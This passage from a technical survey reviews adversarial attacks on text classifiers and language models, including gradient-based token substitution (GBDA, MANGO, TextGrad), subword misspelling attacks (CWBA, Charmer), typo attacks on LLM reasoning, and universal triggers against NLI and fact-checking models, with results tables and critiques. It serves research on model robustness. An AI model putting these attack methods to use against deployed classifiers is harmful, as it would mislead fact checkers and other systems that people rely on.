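On Yelp, the transferred attack reduced accuracy further than the white-box attack on BERT, which left it at 4.4%. But the transferred attack was allowed ten times as many samples, and its texts were less similar to the originals (0.83 instead of 0.94). Guo and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied λ_sim. A lower weight produced more aggressive changes, which transferred to other models with fewer queries.

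The tests don't show how much of the transfer is due to the gradients, because they lack a control that swaps the same number of tokens at random and reaches the same similarity as GBDA. Such a control is needed because Berger and colleagues fooled BERT on nearly all texts with random word swaps when they placed no constraints on meaning.

In these tests, GPT-2 was trained on the same data as BERT. Guo and colleagues also tried a GPT-2 trained on the other review dataset. Samples optimised on the IMDb model reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp to 26.1%, with an average of 319 queries, and samples optimised on the Yelp model reduced its accuracy on IMDb to 11.1%, with an average of 138. An attacker who knows the task but lacks the training data can therefore still reduce accuracy considerably.

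### Texts written without the fluency term

Guo and colleagues attacked GPT-2 on AG News with and without the fluency term to see its effect. One text reported that the European Commission would approve accession talks with Turkey. With the fluency term, the attack replaced "European Commission" with "eurozone Union" and "Turkey" with "Barcelona", and the predicted class changed from World to Business. The altered text is odd but consists of English words.

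Without the fluency term, the same report began "Turkey a step closer to Uber Thecom Commission" and mentioned "accessrage negotiations". These nonsense words form where tokens meet. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a token that starts a word usually includes the space before it. If the attack replaces such a token with one that has no space, the new token runs into the previous word, as in "Thecom". In "accessrage", the attack kept the first piece of "accession" and replaced the ending. In a second, worse example from the preprint by Guo and colleagues, a report on personal computer sales gained "2010qua", "doublearound" and "Chinalo ru Russia". With the fluency term, the attack only changed "PC Market" to "PC Index" and "computers" to "consumers".

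Without the term, the classifier's confidence in the wrong class fell from 100% to 77% for the first report and from 98% to 96% for the second.

The term also doesn't guarantee that the altered text makes sense. In a later test on BERT, GBDA changed "key decision makers are not important to decided things" to "key decision makers are noted fairchild – emery associates".

### Retokenisation and the fixed number of tokens

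GBDA chooses tokens, which can change when the text is retokenised. Guo and colleagues give an example in which the attack chose "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokeniser split that word into "juic" and "y". The text still fooled the model. They found that about 2% of tokens change in this way. They calculated all their accuracies after retokenisation, so the results describe texts that someone could type. An attacker could avoid the problem by drawing new samples until one splits into the tokens the attack chose.

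The fixed number of tokens is a stricter limit. The matrix has one row for each token of the original text, and each row produces exactly one token, so the attack can only replace tokens. Inserting or deleting a token would change the number of rows, which no small adjustment of the scores can do, so the gradient can't guide either change. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not easily extend to insertions and deletions, and that this may make the texts less natural.

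GBDA keeps the total number of tokens fixed, so replacing the one-token "boston" with the three-token "bosfon" would mean overwriting two neighbouring tokens. A two-token name can become another two-token name or two ordinary words, but a one-token adjective can't become a two-token synonym unless another word disappears. GBDA removes the need to list combinations of subwords, but replacing a word with one that has a different number of tokens is still a problem.

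The size of the matrix is another drawback. For a 300-token text and BERT's vocabulary, it has more than nine million scores, although most attacks change only a few tokens. Guo and colleagues call this highly over-parameterised.

### The loss caused by rounding

Even with Gumbel noise, the search optimises mixtures of tokens, and the attack gets worse when real tokens replace them. Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, attribute this to rounding every position at once, because small errors at many positions add up. Their attack, MANGO, uses GBDA's loss but rounds one position at a time and adjusts the remaining positions after each rounding.

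MANGO first optimises the whole matrix, without Gumbel noise. It then selects the position whose probabilities are most spread out, since rounding there is likely to do the most damage and should happen while many other positions can still be adjusted to compensate. It shortlists up to five tokens for that position, favouring those that have a high probability and lie in the direction that lowers the loss. It runs the model with each of them, permanently fixes the best one and optimises the remaining positions again. It repeats this process until every position holds a real token.

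Gaiński and Bałazy compared MANGO with GBDA and with a "naive" version that rounds everything in one go. The target was BERT, and the figures are its accuracy on 1,000 training texts from each dataset:

| Dataset | Before attack | All at once, no noise | GBDA | MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 99.6% | 43.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| IMDb | 98.2% | 30.5% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Yelp | 99.9% | 35.1% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
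| MNLI, premise | 94.7% | 31.6% | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 94.7% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They also traced the loss during the attack on nine IMDb reviews. The naive version had the lowest loss of the three before rounding, but its loss rose sharply when the mixtures were rounded to tokens. GBDA's loss was higher before rounding but rose much less. MANGO's loss jumped each time a token was fixed, then fell again, and ended lowest. Much of the mixtures' realism therefore comes from the Gumbel noise, and rounding in steps usually works better than adding the noise.

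GBDA's advantage on Yelp is an exception that the rounding argument doesn't explain. GBDA draws many samples and needs only one to succeed, which gives it some protection against a bad rounding. MANGO's step-by-step rounding takes longer on long texts. It made about 500 queries per AG News text and 1,650 per IMDb review, while GBDA made about 1,100 on both. Like GBDA, MANGO can't insert or delete tokens.

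Gaiński and Bałazy also built a version that estimates the gradient by adding noise to the scores and observing the loss. It avoids backpropagation but still feeds mixtures of tokens to the target model, so it wouldn't work through an interface that accepts only text. It reduced accuracy on AG News to 9.7% using about 3,700 queries per text, but the texts it produced were far less fluent than MANGO's.

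### Changing few embeddings with the block-sparse attack

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, returned to moving the embeddings themselves. This needs far fewer numbers than GBDA's matrix, since each position has only one vector. With rᵢ for the change to the i-th token's embedding, their attack minimises

−(classifier's loss) + α Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖

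The penalty is the group lasso from Seq2Sick, which keeps most tokens unchanged. The attack starts with a large α and lowers α only if the attack fails, so easy texts should need few changes. The attack has no separate term for fluency.

After each step, the attack rounds each moved vector to the real token whose embedding is closest to it in direction. (The printed formula would select the least similar token, but the paper's description makes clear that the closest is meant.) The attack continues from the rounded text only if it hasn't produced that text before. Otherwise it steps again from the unrounded vectors, so small steps can add up, as in T-PGD.

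Against GPT-2, the block-sparse attack reduced accuracy to 0.4% on AG News and 1.8% on Yelp, compared with 6.6% and 2.9% for GBDA. Its texts were somewhat less similar to the originals, scoring 0.87 on both datasets, while GBDA's scored 0.90 and 0.94. The comparison on MNLI is unclear because Sadrizadeh and colleagues list GBDA's results as 2.8% for the premise and 11.0% for the hypothesis, while GBDA's own paper lists them the other way round. If Sadrizadeh and colleagues swapped only GBDA's labels, the block-sparse attack did better on both, with 3.0% on the premise and 1.3% on the hypothesis.

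In one of GBDA's published examples, a Yelp reviewer gave a restaurant "5 stars for history, 0 for food quality and flavor". Changing only the 0 to a 1 switched the prediction from negative, with 99.9% confidence, to positive, with 96.5%.

### Choosing positions and tokens together in TextGrad

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) keeps GBDA's idea of optimising probabilities but limits which tokens can be used as replacements. A masked language model generates candidates for each position from the original text, as in BERT-Attack. TextGrad then removes antonyms, stop words and subwords, so each replacement is a whole word with its own vocabulary entry. It may change at most one token for every four words in the text.

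TextGrad uses separate probabilities for whether to change a position and which candidate to use there. If the probability of changing a position is 0.8 and its candidates have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first candidate appears in 56% of samples and the original token stays in 20%. At each step, the attack samples 20 texts made of real tokens, runs the target on them and averages the gradients. It then adjusts the probabilities and moves them back within the permitted limits. Since the target only receives real tokens during the search, the attack doesn't depend on mixtures that might fail after rounding.

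After 20 steps, TextGrad draws 20 final texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the target. If none does, it starts again from a different point, up to ten times. Hou and colleagues compared it with GBDA on BERT. RTE and QNLI are further datasets of sentence pairs, and lower perplexity means more predictable text:

| Dataset | TextGrad success | GBDA success | TextGrad perplexity | GBDA perplexity |
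|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.5% | 85.7% | 266 | 314 |
| MNLI | 94.1% | 93.4% | 193 | 290 |
| RTE | 71.9% | 68.2% | 203 | 471 |
| QNLI | 70.5% | 63.5% | 298 | 1,473 |
| AG News | 74.5% | 70.3% | 303 | 457 |

TextGrad was also about three times as fast on SST-2, at 3.7 seconds per text instead of 11.4. It did this while limiting the number of changes, which GBDA doesn't do. However, part of its lead in success rate comes from the restarts. Without them, its success rate fell to 91.9% on MNLI, 67.4% on RTE and 68.9% on AG News, slightly below GBDA in each case. The gain in fluency is more consistent, probably in large part because the candidate list contains only words that are plausible according to a language model.

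Hou and colleagues could not run GBDA on RoBERTa or ALBERT because its published code supplied a suitable language model only for BERT's vocabulary. TextGrad avoids this problem because it can take both candidates and fluency scores from the masked language model that matches the target.

TextGrad is fast enough to generate adversarial examples during training. A BERT classifier trained on them kept 50.6% accuracy on SST-2 under a TextGrad attack, compared with 6.0% after ordinary training. But its accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 93.1% to 80.4%.

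Fluent replacements can still reverse a review's sentiment. Four annotators labelled 100 SST-2 texts that TextGrad had altered to fool a classifier, and their labels matched the original labels only 43.5% of the time. Because SST-2 has two classes, the annotators agreed with the classifier more often than with the original labels.

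## CWBA, which misspells words by replacing subwords

A misspelling is less likely than a new word to reverse a review's meaning, but an attacker can't get gradients for single letters from BERT. Liu and colleagues' Character-level White-Box Attack (CWBA) uses subwords instead. It splits a word into subwords before the search starts, then uses gradients to replace one in the middle. The joined subwords form a misspelled word.

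Splitting the word in advance also deals with the problem that "boston" is one token in BERT and "bosfon" is three. If the attacker feeds the model "boston" as "bo", "##st" and "##on", they can swap "##st" for "##sf", another vocabulary entry, without shifting the rest of the sentence.

### One word through the attack

For the sentence "the game in boston was long", CWBA computes the gradient of the same margin loss that GBDA uses. It ranks the words by the length of their gradients, averaging over the pieces of any word that BERT splits. Suppose "boston" ranks highest.

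The attack then splits the word into pieces. The first piece is the longest vocabulary entry in the first half of the word, and the last piece is the longest in the second half. The ordinary tokeniser splits whatever remains between them. For example, taking "bo" and "##on" from "boston" leaves "##st" in the middle. If the vocabulary also has "##ton", the rule read literally would select that instead and leave only "##s". In their own example, Liu and colleagues split "dallas" into "da", "##ll" and "##as", then replace "##ll" with "##11".

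The attack never changes a word's first and last pieces. Liu and colleagues make these long because a long piece is less likely to merge with neighbouring letters when the tokeniser splits the finished word. This also leaves a short middle piece, for which the vocabulary has the best choice of replacements. The attack can't produce a misspelling that needs a piece missing from the vocabulary, so its strength depends on the vocabulary, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

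Only the middle pieces get adjustable probabilities, which the attack samples with Gumbel-softmax. If a 300-token text has five words under attack, each with one middle piece, the search adjusts about 150,000 scores, compared with more than nine million in GBDA. It minimises

margin loss of the mixture + margin loss of the top piece + 0.1 · visual penalty + 2 · length penalty

The top piece is the one with the highest current probability. Including its loss means the search also tests a real token at every step, which should reduce the damage that rounding does to GBDA.

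For the visual penalty, Liu and colleagues drew every subword in Helvetica and passed the images through ResNet50, an image-recognition network, to get a vector for each. The penalty is the distance between the original subword's vector and the average vector of the mixture. It favours replacements such as "0" for "o".

The length penalty works the same way with numbers of letters. Suppose the mixture in place of "##st" is 70% "##sf", 20% "##t" and 10% "##ing". Its average length is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.9 letters, which is 0.1 short of the original and adds 0.2 to the sum. Because the penalty depends only on the average, an equal mixture of a one-letter and a three-letter piece has no length penalty, although neither piece has the right length.

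When attacking a text classifier, CWBA starts with the two highest-ranked words and runs 300 steps of gradient descent. If the loss is still too high, it adds the next word and starts again, up to 15 words. Otherwise it samples a text and submits it to the model. (The printed pseudocode has this test the wrong way round, but the comments beside it make the intention clear.)

### Results on BERT

Liu and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. They compared CWBA with GBDA and DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that misspells the most vulnerable words. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each attack, with the average number of edits in brackets. An edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of one character.

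| Dataset | Before attack | CWBA | GBDA | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 3.2% (17.3) | 3.5% (76.3) | 23.7% (23.4) |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.0% (18.5) | 4.4% (84.1) | 27.7% (19.8) |
| IMDb | 93.0% | 5.4% (23.4) | 5.6% (84.5) | 28.4% (24.5) |
| DBPedia | 99.2% | 6.9% (19.1) | 7.1% (79.1) | 19.4% (34.5) |

CWBA lowers accuracy barely more than GBDA does, by three texts in a thousand on AG News. On IMDb, GBDA's own paper reports a lower accuracy, 1.8%, than CWBA achieved. CWBA makes far fewer edits, but this is partly because GBDA replaces whole words, and changing "Turkey" to "Barcelona" counts as several edits. DeepWordBug is the fairer comparison because it also misspells words. It left BERT's accuracy 12 to 24 points higher than CWBA did.

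On AG News, CWBA needed 6.1 queries per text, GBDA 5.8 and DeepWordBug 319. CWBA's count can't include the gradient steps, since a single round has 300 of them.

In one AG News text, the changes included "econ0my" for "economy", and the prediction moved from Business to Science/Technology. In a Yelp review, the attack changed "rock" to "robk", "rings" to "riigs", "baby" to "bacy" and "stating" to "staging". "Staging" is a real word with a different meaning. HotFlip's character attack excluded such changes, but CWBA has no rule against them.

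Misspelling also suits tasks in which the model labels individual words. In named-entity recognition, for example, the model finds names and labels each with the kind of thing it refers to, so replacing a name with another word could change the correct label. On the CoNLL-2003 dataset, CWBA lowered BERT's F1 score, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its labels that are right, from 93.2 to 14.4. It made an average of 2.9 edits per name. DeepWordBug lowered the score to 38.4 with 7.5 edits.

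#### Which parts of the attack matter

Liu and colleagues removed parts of CWBA one at a time and attacked AG News again:

| Version | Accuracy after attack | Queries | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 3.2% | 6.1 | 17.3 |
| Random choice of words | 54.2% | 13.4 | 26.7 |
| No visual penalty | 2.7% | 5.6 | 25.6 |
| No length penalty | 3.0% | 5.8 | 26.7 |
| Neither penalty | 2.4% | 4.8 | 37.8 |

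Choosing the right words matters most. The two penalties more than halve the number of edits and weaken the attack by less than one point. The comparison leaves out a version that picks words by gradient but misspells them at random, so it can't show how much the gradient helps find the new middle piece.

### A spelling attack without gradients

In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) reran CWBA and compared it with their own attack, Charmer, which uses the model's scores but no gradients. Charmer treats the gaps between characters as empty places, so it can insert a character by filling a gap and delete one by emptying a place. It puts a space in each place in turn and records the loss. At the 20 places where the loss is highest, it tries every character that occurs in the dataset and makes the best change. It repeats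 this until the model makes a mistake or the attack reaches its edit limit (20 on AG News).

The results for BERT on AG News were:

| Attack | Success rate | Edits | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWBA | 86.7% | 15.7 | 174 |
| GBDA | 42.1% | 17.8 | 13.9 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 8.7 |

The three older attacks did worse here than in the tests by Liu and colleagues, whose figures imply success rates of about 97%, 96% and 75%. Such results therefore depend a lot on the settings and the classifier. On SST-2, CWBA succeeded on 72.9% of texts, while Charmer succeeded on all of them with an average of 1.5 edits.

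Charmer submits far more texts to the model than CWBA. For a text of 300 characters, ranking the possible edit positions alone takes 601 trials per edit. The number of trials would matter to someone attacking a remote service, but an attacker who can compute gradients already has the model and can run them locally. In these tests, Charmer took a twentieth of CWBA's time and made less than a quarter of the edits. It also has no vocabulary limit, and it tests every candidate as written text, so retokenisation can't undo a successful trial.

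### When the tokeniser splits the word differently

Retokenisation splits "bosfon" into the attacker's three pieces, but it can split "boslon" into two pieces. Liu and colleagues found that the tokeniser split 31.2% of the altered words differently from the attack. They report that this caused 3% attack failures, or 35% of all failures, and that poor optimisation caused the rest. If the 3% is a share of all attacks, about 8.6% of attacks failed. That failure rate is higher than on any of the four text-classification datasets, so the figures probably include the word-labelling tasks.

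A different split often still fools the model because neither split restores the original token. BERT has learned a good deal about the embedding of "boston", which is missing whether the misspelling is split into three pieces or two. Much of the damage may come from that absence rather than from the pieces that replace the token. The loss also uses a margin of 7, so the wrong class's lead can shrink somewhat without changing the prediction.

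Research on ordinary typing errors supports this explanation. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared five families of tokenisers and found that changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenisers which keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors, because an error breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. The pieces can also be rare. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), the misspelling "asssembly" splits into "ass" and "sembly", and a model may have had little training on "sembly".

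Some models are sensitive to how a word is split into subwords, even when it is spelled correctly. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions about the letters inside words, using only the standard splits. Random splits of the same text then lowered its accuracy by 29.8%. By contrast, *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a Chinese knowledge test fell only from 77.8 to 74.2 when the text was split into single characters. The share of CWBA's attacks that survive retokenisation may therefore vary between models. On a sensitive model, the artificial split could cause part of the error that the attacker sees during the search, and that part could disappear when the written word is retokenised.

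### Whether readers still see the same label

Liu and colleagues claim that the altered texts keep their original labels. To test this, they had three people label 100 sentences from each of four datasets, before and after the attack, and then find and correct the altered words. ATIS and SNIPS contain short requests, such as questions about flights, in which the model labels individual words.

| Dataset | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered texts | Altered words found | Altered words corrected |
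|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.3% | 80.8% | 93.4% | 82.4% |
| Yelp | 91.2% | 82.2% | 92.4% | 83.1% |
| SNIPS | 96.3% | 92.1% | 97.8% | 90.5% |
| ATIS | 97.2% | 94.5% | 99.1% | 93.3% |

The claim holds fairly well for ATIS and SNIPS, where the attack made only about two edits per labelled item. On AG News, the judges' accuracy fell by 9.5 points, compared with less than two points in HotFlip's test on the same dataset. The misspellings seem to have caused the judges to mislabel roughly one text in ten, so an attack success rate that doesn't account for this is too high.

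It is unclear which dataset the Yelp row describes, because the paper's text lists DBPedia instead. The difference matters because DBPedia's labels are topics and Yelp's are sentiments. The topic of a misspelled text is easier to recognise than the sentiment of a misspelled review, which may depend on a single adjective.

The judges also found more than nine in ten of the altered words, so the changes are easy to see, at least for someone looking for them. The judges failed to correct about one in six on AG News and Yelp.

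Training BERT with CWBA's examples raised its accuracy under attack on AG News from 3.2% to 60.3%, which Liu and colleagues take as a further sign that the examples had kept their labels. This is weak evidence, because a model trained to give the original label to misspelled texts will do so more often whether or not a reader would agree with that label.

### Defences against misspellings

A developer can also put a spelling corrector in front of the classifier. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested their attack, Charmer, against one such corrector and against a defence that groups similar spellings together before BERT reads them. Earlier tests of these defences had restricted the attacker to lowercase English letters in the middle of longer words, with only one change per word. Under these rules, Charmer succeeded on 70.3% of SST-2 texts against the corrector and 0.96% against the grouping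 defence. With no restrictions, it succeeded on 100% against both. Dropping only the rule about lowercase letters raised its success against the grouping defence to 98.1%.

CWBA leaves the beginning and end of each word intact, as those rules require, but replacements such as "econ0my" and "Fr€nch" break the rule about letters. The defences might therefore do little against CWBA, though Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested them only with Charmer.

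Training on misspellings has a narrower effect than the results for CWBA alone suggest. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on one-edit Charmer examples, the success rate of one-edit attacks on SST-2 fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, but that of the word-replacement attack TextFooler stayed at 95.2%. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 92.4% to 87.2%.

### Typing errors in large language models

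*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient only to choose which words to change, the step that mattered most in CWBA. Its attack picks the words with the largest gradients and makes random typing errors in them, such as hitting a neighbouring key, doubling or dropping a letter, or adding a space. It then runs the model on each version and keeps the one that makes the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question" most likely.

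The attack uses the target reply only to induce wrong answers, which are what the experiment measures. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 38.6% with one edit, 27.1% with four and 19.2% with eight. Four random errors lowered it only to 39.2%. The attack chose its errors by using gradients and testing many versions, while the random control did neither, so the gap doesn't isolate the gradient's contribution. Questions altered to mislead Mistral-7B also lowered the accuracy of the larger Mixtral-8×7B, from 68.5% to 57.9% with four edits.

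Typing errors also affected newer models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that random errors lowered accuracy in every model family it tested, by an amount that depended on the task. Qwen models were almost unaffected by 10% noise when judging whether one sentence follows from another, but 70% noise reduced their accuracy on mathematics problems from around 40% to around 27%.

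### Models that read characters or bytes

A model without a subword tokeniser avoids the sudden change from one familiar token to several unfamiliar ones when a word is misspelled. *ByT5* (2021) introduced a model that reads the bytes that encode text, and reported that byte-level models are more robust to corrupted input. Their main drawback is that they need more computation, because byte sequences are much longer.

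More recent comparisons also found that models that read characters or bytes handle random character errors better. Tao and colleagues trained four models in the same way to compare the meanings of sentences. When they replaced 10% of characters at random, CANINE, which reads characters, kept 70% of its original score, while three subword models kept 49% to 55%. All four did about equally well when the researchers deleted words instead. The model in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), which combines byte-level and word-level processing, lost less accuracy than a tokeniser-based model when the researchers shuffled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word.

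This robustness can come at a price. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compared models with seven billion parameters on programming problems:

| Model | Solved, original prompts | Solved, altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser-based | 32.9% | 14.9% |
| Byte-level | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| Trained mostly on compressed text | 32.9% | 19.1% |

The last model seems to avoid the trade-off, but the totals are weak evidence about spelling because the largest differences came from changes to spacing and indentation.

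None of these comparisons used a gradient attack. A white-box attacker can compute a gradient for every letter in a model that takes characters as input, but not in BERT. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a character-based model on random misspellings, it gained little protection from HotFlip. Resistance to random misspellings is therefore poor evidence that a model can resist misspellings chosen by an attacker.

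## Fact-checking triggers that change the true label

HotFlip, GBDA and CWBA alter one text at a time, so the attacker has to search again for each new text. A universal trigger is a word or short token sequence that an attacker adds unchanged to many texts. Once someone has found a trigger, other people can use it without access to the model. But because the trigger isn't adapted to each text, a word that doesn't affect the meaning of one sentence may reverse the meaning of another.

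### Finding one trigger for many texts

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, extended HotFlip's swap score from one text to a whole dataset. The attacker chooses a target class and the length of the trigger, fills the trigger with a word such as "the", and puts it in front of every text. The loss here is low when the model predicts the target class, so the attacker tries to lower it. The search repeats these steps:

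1. Run a batch of texts with the current trigger and compute the gradient of the loss at the trigger's embedding for each text.
2. Average the gradients over the batch.
3. Use the average to score every token in the vocabulary as a replacement, and shortlist the tokens with the lowest scores.
4. Run the model with each shortlisted token and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.

The score in step 3 is HotFlip's swap score, (e_new − e_old) · ḡ, where ḡ is the averaged gradient.

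Suppose that the current trigger has the embedding (0, 0) and that a batch of two texts gives the gradients (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Their average is (−0.6, 0). Two invented replacement words would score as follows:

| Replacement | Embedding | Score on text 1 | Score on text 2 | Score from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | (0.2, −1.0) | −0.92 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Word B | (1.0, 0.0) | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

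An attacker targeting only the first text would choose word A, which hinders the attack on the second. Averaging over the two texts selects word B, which helps the attack on both.

Wallace and colleagues also tried moving the trigger's embedding a small step and rounding to the nearest token, but that search took longer to converge.

### One-word triggers in natural language inference

Natural language inference is the task that MNLI sets, with the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. Wallace and colleagues attacked three models trained on SNLI, another dataset of such sentence pairs, by putting one word in front of the hypothesis. They used the gradients of two models, ESIM and DA, and tested whether the triggers transferred to a third, DA-ELMo. The table gives each model's accuracy for some of the triggers:

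| True label of the original pair | Trigger | DA | ESIM | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (no trigger) | 89.46% | 89.49% | 90.88% |
| | nobody | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.50% |
| | never | 1.07% | 0.50% | 0.15% |
| | sad | 0.50% | 1.51% | 0.71% |
| | championship | 0.06% | 0.83% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | (no trigger) | 79.71% | 84.62% | 83.04% |
| | nobody | 8.45% | 0.53% | 13.61% |
| | sleeps | 14.82% | 4.57% | 22.34% |
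| Contradiction | (no trigger) | 84.80% | 86.31% | 85.17% |
| | joyously | 70.93% | 73.31% | 60.67% |

With "nobody" in front, DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. "Sad" and "championship" mostly changed its answer to neutral.

Some of these answers may be correct. If the premise describes a man in a park, it entails "a man is outdoors". A reader might take "sad a man is outdoors" to mean that the man is sad, which the premise doesn't establish, so "neutral" would be the right label. Wallace and colleagues don't report having people relabel the altered pairs.

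Their own explanation is that the models had learned which words tend to go with which label in SNLI. They measured this association with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ]

PMI is high when a word occurs with a label more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction, and the triggers "cats" and "sleeping" were also near the top. Wallace and colleagues also picked words by PMI instead of gradients. "No", "tv" and "naked" lowered DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%. Since "tv" and "naked" don't negate the sentence that follows, these results are good evidence that the models rely on word patterns.

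Contradiction pairs were much harder to flip. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap for a particular pair.

The gradient may add little when the trigger is a single word. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the gradient search on SNLI and also tested randomly drawn words. The gradient search found "mars", which lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 0.1%. The random search found "sisters", which lowered it to 0.6%.

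For sentiment classifiers, Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words so that the search couldn't return a trigger that changed the true label, such as "amazing" for negative reviews. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Arockiaraj and colleagues wanted more natural triggers and allowed sentiment words. With triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", accuracy on positive reviews fell from 91% to as low as 4%. They count this as a success, but a reader could reasonably call a review that opens with those words negative, or at least mixed.

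### Triggers against a fact checker

The same problem arises in fact-checking, where a single word can make a true claim false. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences. They altered many of the claims, for example by negating them or replacing a name. In a separate step, annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia and labelled it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Researchers still use the dataset. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) took 193 of its 293 test claims from FEVER and its successor, FEVER 2.0.

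Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, trained RoBERTa to label each FEVER claim, given its evidence, as SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO (NEI). They then used the search by Wallace and colleagues to find one-token triggers to put in front of the claims, leaving the evidence unchanged.

They ran the search for every combination of original and target label and reported the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The scores with triggers are averages over the ten best triggers. The last column comes from a second version of the attack, which also tries to preserve the claim's meaning:

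| Original label → target label | F1 without trigger | F1 with trigger | F1 with meaning-preserving trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS → REFUTES | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| SUPPORTS → NEI | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 |
| REFUTES → SUPPORTS | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| REFUTES → NEI | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 |
| NEI → REFUTES | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 |
| NEI → SUPPORTS | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 |
| All | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 |

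The fall from 0.938 to 0.060 is by far the largest. But Atanasova and colleagues found that 8 of the 18 top triggers (three for each of the six combinations) were negation words, such as "nothing", "nobody", "neither" and "nowhere". The strongest single trigger lowered F1 to 0.014. The main text of *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* implies that this trigger was a negation word, but the appendix lists it as "only".

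### Whether REFUTES has become the correct answer

One of the examples in FEVER's guidelines for annotators is the claim "Frank Sinatra is a musician". The evidence describes him as "one of the best-selling music artists of all time", so the correct label is SUPPORTS. If an attacker adds "none", the claim becomes "none Frank Sinatra is a musician", and there are at least three ways to label it:

- A reader who takes "none" as a denial would say that the sentence now claims Sinatra is not a musician. REFUTES is then correct, and the attack has failed.
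- A reader who treats "none" as a stray word would keep the label SUPPORTS. The model has then made a mistake, and the attack has succeeded.
- An annotator who follows FEVER's guidelines would skip the claim because it is ungrammatical. It then has no true label in FEVER's terms.

Atanasova and colleagues favour the first reading and say that "none" turns such a claim into a valid REFUTES claim. They are more cautious when they discuss their results, where they suggest that the best triggers succeed partly because they change the claim's meaning.

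"Only" is a clearer case. "Only Frank Sinatra is a musician" is grammatical but false, and the evidence contradicts it by describing him as one of many artists. A model that answers REFUTES is right, but its F1 score drops because the answer doesn't match the original label.

The score of 0.060 therefore includes both real mistakes and correct answers, and the experiment doesn't show how many of each. Atanasova and colleagues had people judge the claims that a language model later wrote, but report no human labels for claims with only a trigger added in front.

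*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) says that this attack keeps claims grammatical and coherent and works particularly well for flipping "Supported" to "Refuted". This merges two separate results. The bare triggers caused the very large fall in F1, but they often reverse the claim's meaning and rarely leave a grammatical sentence. The language model produced the coherent claims, which lowered F1 much less. By the survey's own criteria, an effective attack must preserve fluency and keep the label consistent.

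### Adding a similarity objective

To find triggers that keep the label, Atanasova and colleagues added a second RoBERTa model, trained to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 5. Its loss L′ is low when it gives the claims with and without the trigger the maximum rating. The search now looks for the token that minimises

(e_new − e_old) · ∇L + (o_new − o_old) · ∇L′

The first term estimates the change in the fact checker's loss. The second estimates the change in the similarity model's loss, where o denotes that model's embeddings. With invented numbers, "nothing" might score −0.9 on the first term and 0.7 on the second, for a total of −0.2, while "already" might score −0.4 and 0.1, for a total of −0.3. The search would choose "already", although "nothing" misleads the fact checker more.

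The new triggers contained far fewer negation words. Atanasova and colleagues count one among the top 18, although their appendix seems to list two, "never" and "didn". But the attack also became much weaker. For attacks from SUPPORTS to REFUTES, the average F1 rose from 0.060 to 0.702. For attacks from NEI to SUPPORTS, the triggers did no damage. Individual triggers varied widely around the 0.702 average, with a spread of 0.237, so the best ones probably still did considerable damage.

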